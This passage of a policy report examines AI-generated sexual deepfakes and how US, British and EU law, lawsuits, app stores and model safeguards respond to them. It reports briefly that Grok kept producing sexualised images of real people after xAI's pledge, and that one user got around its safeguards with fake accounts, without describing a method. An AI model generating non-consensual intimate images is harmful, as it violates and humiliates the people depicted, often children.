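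That figure counts very different things as "linked". Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were live on the sites. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify app next to a politician's biography or portrait. Many of the other results were search records for pages that no longer worked, and some of those pages may never have held an image. Still, a politician would have had to search hundreds of obscure sites to find out which of these applied to her, and European rules mostly leave that work to the victim.

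The culprit is hardest to identify when the image comes from a stranger. *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (Felicity, 2026) reports that by late September 2026, British police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases of images made with Grok. The accounts were anonymous, police had trouble getting information from X, and some suspects were overseas. Police have more success when the company that runs the tool helps. *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a man accused of using fake accounts to get around Grok's safeguards. Police began investigating him partly because of reports about his activity.

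In schools, pupils often know who made a picture, so the delay usually comes after that person is identified. Detectives in Louisiana took three weeks to bring their first charge over the images at Sixth Ward Middle School. That was quick for a criminal case but far too slow to stop the pictures from spreading on a school bus.

### Many laws and few known prosecutions

American states have quickly passed laws on sexual deepfakes. The number with such a law rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025 (Ballotpedia, *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report*, 2025) and had reached 46 by 9 January 2026 (Ballotpedia, *Deepfake policy in the United States*). Only 18 of those 46 states had addressed both child abuse material and intimate images of adults.

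Not all of these are criminal laws. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports only that over half of the states have made non-consensual sexual deepfakes a crime, and that penalties and how the law applies to minors vary widely. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* explains that some states, including California, extended older laws on intimate images, while Louisiana wrote separate ones. The federal Take It Down Act leaves all of these state laws in place.

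Nobody seems to publish a national count of deepfake prosecutions, but the known cases suggest that there have been few. Louisiana's 2024 law apparently produced its first charges in September 2025, and New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution ended in an acquittal a year later. Survey evidence from schools makes it hard to believe that the count is low because the laws deter people so well that few offend. About 17 million teenagers attend American high schools, and if 2% of them have made a deepfake of someone, as Thorn's survey suggests, that is 340,000 people. Even 1,000 prosecutions would reach only one in 340. Many of those images never left the maker's phone, but the odds of prosecution would still be low if nine in ten were harmless.

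Prosecutors also have good reasons not to charge children. Those they do charge usually go to juvenile courts, which emphasize rehabilitation more than adult courts do, and a few states require counselling or classes for some young offenders. These are sensible ways to treat a child who has done something cruel and foolish, but they mean lawmakers can't rely on fear of punishment to deter the group most likely to make fake nudes of classmates.

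### How Britain's laws moved towards the tool

Britain has had longer to find the weak points in its laws. Until 2023, prosecutors in England and Wales had to prove that someone who shared an intimate image meant to cause distress. Figures that the charity Refuge obtained from 24 police forces show that only about 4% of the intimate-image offences they recorded between January 2019 and July 2022 had led to a charge or summons. That is half the rate in the illustration above, and it excludes victims who never went to the police. 5KBW, a London barristers' chambers, writes that lawyers saw the need to prove intent as an important cause of low prosecution rates. Parliament removed that requirement in the Online Safety Act 2023.

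The 2023 reform covered people who shared a fake image or threatened to, but not people who only made one. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, Parliament was following the Law Commission, the law reform adviser, which had recommended against an offence of making such images on the grounds that the harm came from publication, or the fear of it. That is a serious argument against punishing what people do in private, but it works badly when a chatbot makes the image and posts it in the same step.

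Parliament changed its mind in 2025 and made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. According to Digital Policy Alert, the act became law on 19 June 2025, but the offence took effect only on 6 February 2026. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the government's eventual decision to bring the offence into force to the controversy over Grok. By the time it took effect, people had been using Grok to digitally undress strangers for weeks, and prosecutors couldn't apply the new offence to those earlier acts.

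The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* went further and made the tool itself illegal. Since 29 June 2026, anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a "generator of purported intimate images" can go to prison for up to three years. Company directors who agree to the offence can be charged personally. A tool is covered if a reasonable person would think it was for making such images, so a seller can't avoid liability by labelling a nudify app as a photo editor. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making these images without consent.

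### Letting victims sue

Victims who can't get a prosecutor to take their case may be able to sue. The main American proposal is the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue in federal court. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared such an image without consent, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits.

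Some of the bill's provisions suit children. Victims would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later, so a girl who learned at 14 of a fake image of herself could sue until she was 28. Courts could also let her use a pseudonym, which matters because a lawsuit might draw new attention to the image.

The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives had not voted on it by early December. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake* reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned in November to ask for a vote. According to Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, supporters will have to start again if this Congress ends without a House vote.

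Even if the bill passes, a victim will still need to find the person responsible, and a $150,000 judgment against a teenager may be worth very little. The bill seems aimed at the people who make and share images, and it is unclear whether a court would find that an app company "knowingly" made one.

In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. After she criticised Grok, users had made sexualised fakes of her, including a video in which someone appeared to drug her. She wants the court to order lasting technical measures that stop Grok from making such fakes again. A win would come too late to prevent the harm to Asato, but it could protect others before anyone targets them.

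### Did the new duties come with money?

The Take It Down Act gave the FTC a new enforcement duty without a new appropriation. In Britain, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police ten pages of guidance on that offence, but it came out on 15 October, 15 weeks after the offence took effect. There is no public sign that the school laws in Illinois, Louisiana or Pennsylvania came with money for training or detectives. Oregon paid for more staff, but to handle the tips it already had.

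Investigating school cases would probably require little extra money. Pennsylvania has roughly 3,000 public schools. If 8% learn of a case each year and already refer 38% of cases to the police, police will receive about 150 more a year under the state's new reporting law. At 40 hours each, those cases would take about 6,000 hours, the working time of three or four detectives statewide. Some cases will take far longer, as Lancaster's did, and a few more detectives won't clear the queue of phones waiting for examination. But a legislature that requires schools to report cases could easily pay for the extra detective time.

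### What upstream controls have done so far

| Control | What it does | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British tool offence | Prison for people who make or supply nudify tools | In force for five months, effect unknown |
| EU ban | Fines for AI systems that make intimate fakes or CSAM | In force since 2 December, too new to judge |
| San Francisco lawsuit | Sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in 2024 | Ten offline or unavailable in California by June 2025 |
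| App-store and advertising removals | Cut off the ways customers find apps | Companies removed some, but others kept appearing |
| Limits on Grok | xAI's own restrictions from January 2026 | Grok still produced sexualised images afterwards |

The EU ban is the broadest. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it took effect less than six months later. It covers the sale and use of systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). General image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as software that detects abusive requests, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

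A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that, the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudify apps out of their app stores, search results and other services. The Commission's detailed guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Like the Take It Down Act, the ban probably misses some fake pictures of people in bikinis, since these may show no intimate parts.

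App stores could do a lot without waiting for a court. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found about 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies then removed some of them. Platforms can also remove ads, but Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps in June 2025 because it kept placing new ads after Meta had taken down the old ones. These removals are fast and cheap, but a company that waits for others to find the apps or ads will always act late.

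Safeguards inside the model would be the most direct control because they would stop the image from being made, but xAI's record shows that a company's promise isn't enough. xAI announced limits on sexualised images of real people in January 2026. In February, Reuters journalists still got such images from Grok, even after telling it that the people had not consented, according to InternetUA. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on the service.

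Upstream rules also depend on enforcement, because an authority has to find the companies that break them, but there are far fewer companies than users. Suppose 100 sites would each produce 1,000 fake images next year. Closing eight of them early could prevent up to 8,000 images. To resolve the same number of cases one at a time, police would need 8,000 successful investigations, each beginning after somebody had been harmed.

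### Do people just move to another site?

The figure of 8,000 images is right only if users of a closed site stop using nudify sites altogether, and some will not. If a site has 40% of all users and three-quarters of them move elsewhere when it closes, total use falls by only 10%. To measure how many users move, researchers would need to track visits to all the main nudify sites before and after one closed. No one seems to have done this for the San Francisco case.

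The available evidence, including Cuevas and Ribeiro's study of three deepfake forums, suggests that many committed users move elsewhere. Shultz and colleagues write that in countries with criminal laws, the tools remain available or, as early evidence may suggest, move underground. Closed sites can also remain in search results. The authorities seized CFAKE, a site for fake pornography, in June 2026, but nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for ten members of the European Parliament. The links no longer lead to the images, but they still connect the politicians' names with pornography. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every page of a site once the authorities have seized it.

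Forum members are a poor guide to what a 14-year-old will do, however. Someone who has spent months on a deepfake forum will look for another if theirs closes, but a boy who acts on impulse after seeing an advertisement may well lose interest if he has to find a hidden site and pay in cryptocurrency. Misuse of Grok rose quickly once it took only a single public reply, which is some evidence for this. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that researchers linked most of them to Grok. Grok's true share is probably lower, because it posts its images in public, where they are unusually easy to find, but convenience clearly attracts users.

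### Speech, overreach and evasion

Critics of upstream rules worry most that the rules will block lawful images, such as parody, art or adults' edited pictures of themselves. The EU's wording partly addresses this by covering only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented, so a cartoon of a naked politician should be allowed. But software can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a cautious company will probably refuse every request to undress a real person. Some adults will lose a feature they had a right to use, which matters, but the loss is small compared with the harm to a pupil whose edited picture is shared around school.

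General tools are harder to regulate. The British law makes the developer prove that it took "all reasonable steps", and a volunteer who publishes an open-weight image model can't know in advance what a court will expect. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to act on the misuse of open-weight models as well. If that meant punishing anyone who publishes a capable image model, it would restrict a lot of harmless work. It would be fairer to pursue people who adapt such a model to produce nudes and offer it to others, as the British offence already allows.

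Controls on devices raise a different concern. In September 2026 the British government announced that it would make technology companies prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). The plan would help with real images as well as fakes. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child-safety groups support it, but privacy experts warn that it involves scanning people's pictures. A phone could check a picture without sending it to anyone, but once every phone has software that does this, a later government could require it to detect something else.

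The easiest way to evade any of these laws is to run the site from another country. A fine of €35 million would do little to deter an anonymous operator with no office or bank account in Europe. That operator still needs customers and a way to take their money, so Shultz and colleagues propose duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register site names. Most of these are large companies that regulators can reach. A few operators will manage without these services but will probably have fewer customers.

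### Which approach suits which harm?

Enforcement after the harm works best when the harm can be undone, there is time to act, and the offender is easy to identify. Controls applied beforehand are worth more when the damage is fast and permanent, or when there are too many offenders to pursue.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Time to act | Offenders | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of pupils and other private people | Rarely | Hours | Many, often children | Upstream, with fast removal |
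| AI-generated CSAM | Rarely | Hours | Many, often anonymous | Both |
| Invented citations | Usually, if someone checks before the ruling | Weeks | People who sign their filings | Downstream |
| Fabricated evidence | Sometimes, on appeal | Months | Usually a named party | Downstream, with money for experts |
| Baseless AI-drafted lawsuits | Mostly, at a cost to the defendant | Months | Many, but all named | Downstream |
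| Cloned-voice fraud | Rarely, once the money has moved | Minutes | Often abroad | Delays and checks at banks |

The case for having AI developers block harmful requests is strongest for fake nudes, because a developer can recognise a request to undress someone. It is weakest for AI-drafted lawsuits, because a developer can't recognise a bad legal claim, and a court can dismiss it later. Child sexual abuse material needs both blocking and enforcement. A developer can block the image, but police still have to find an adult who tried to make it, because that person may also be abusing a real child.

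Neither safeguards set in advance nor enforcement after the harm works well against voice-cloning scams. A company that sells cloned voices can require proof that the speaker agreed, but fraudsters can download free software instead, and police rarely reach a caller in another country. If a bank holds an unusual payment for a few hours, a parent who was told that their daughter needs bail has time to phone her. The bank can do this without knowing whether the voice was real.
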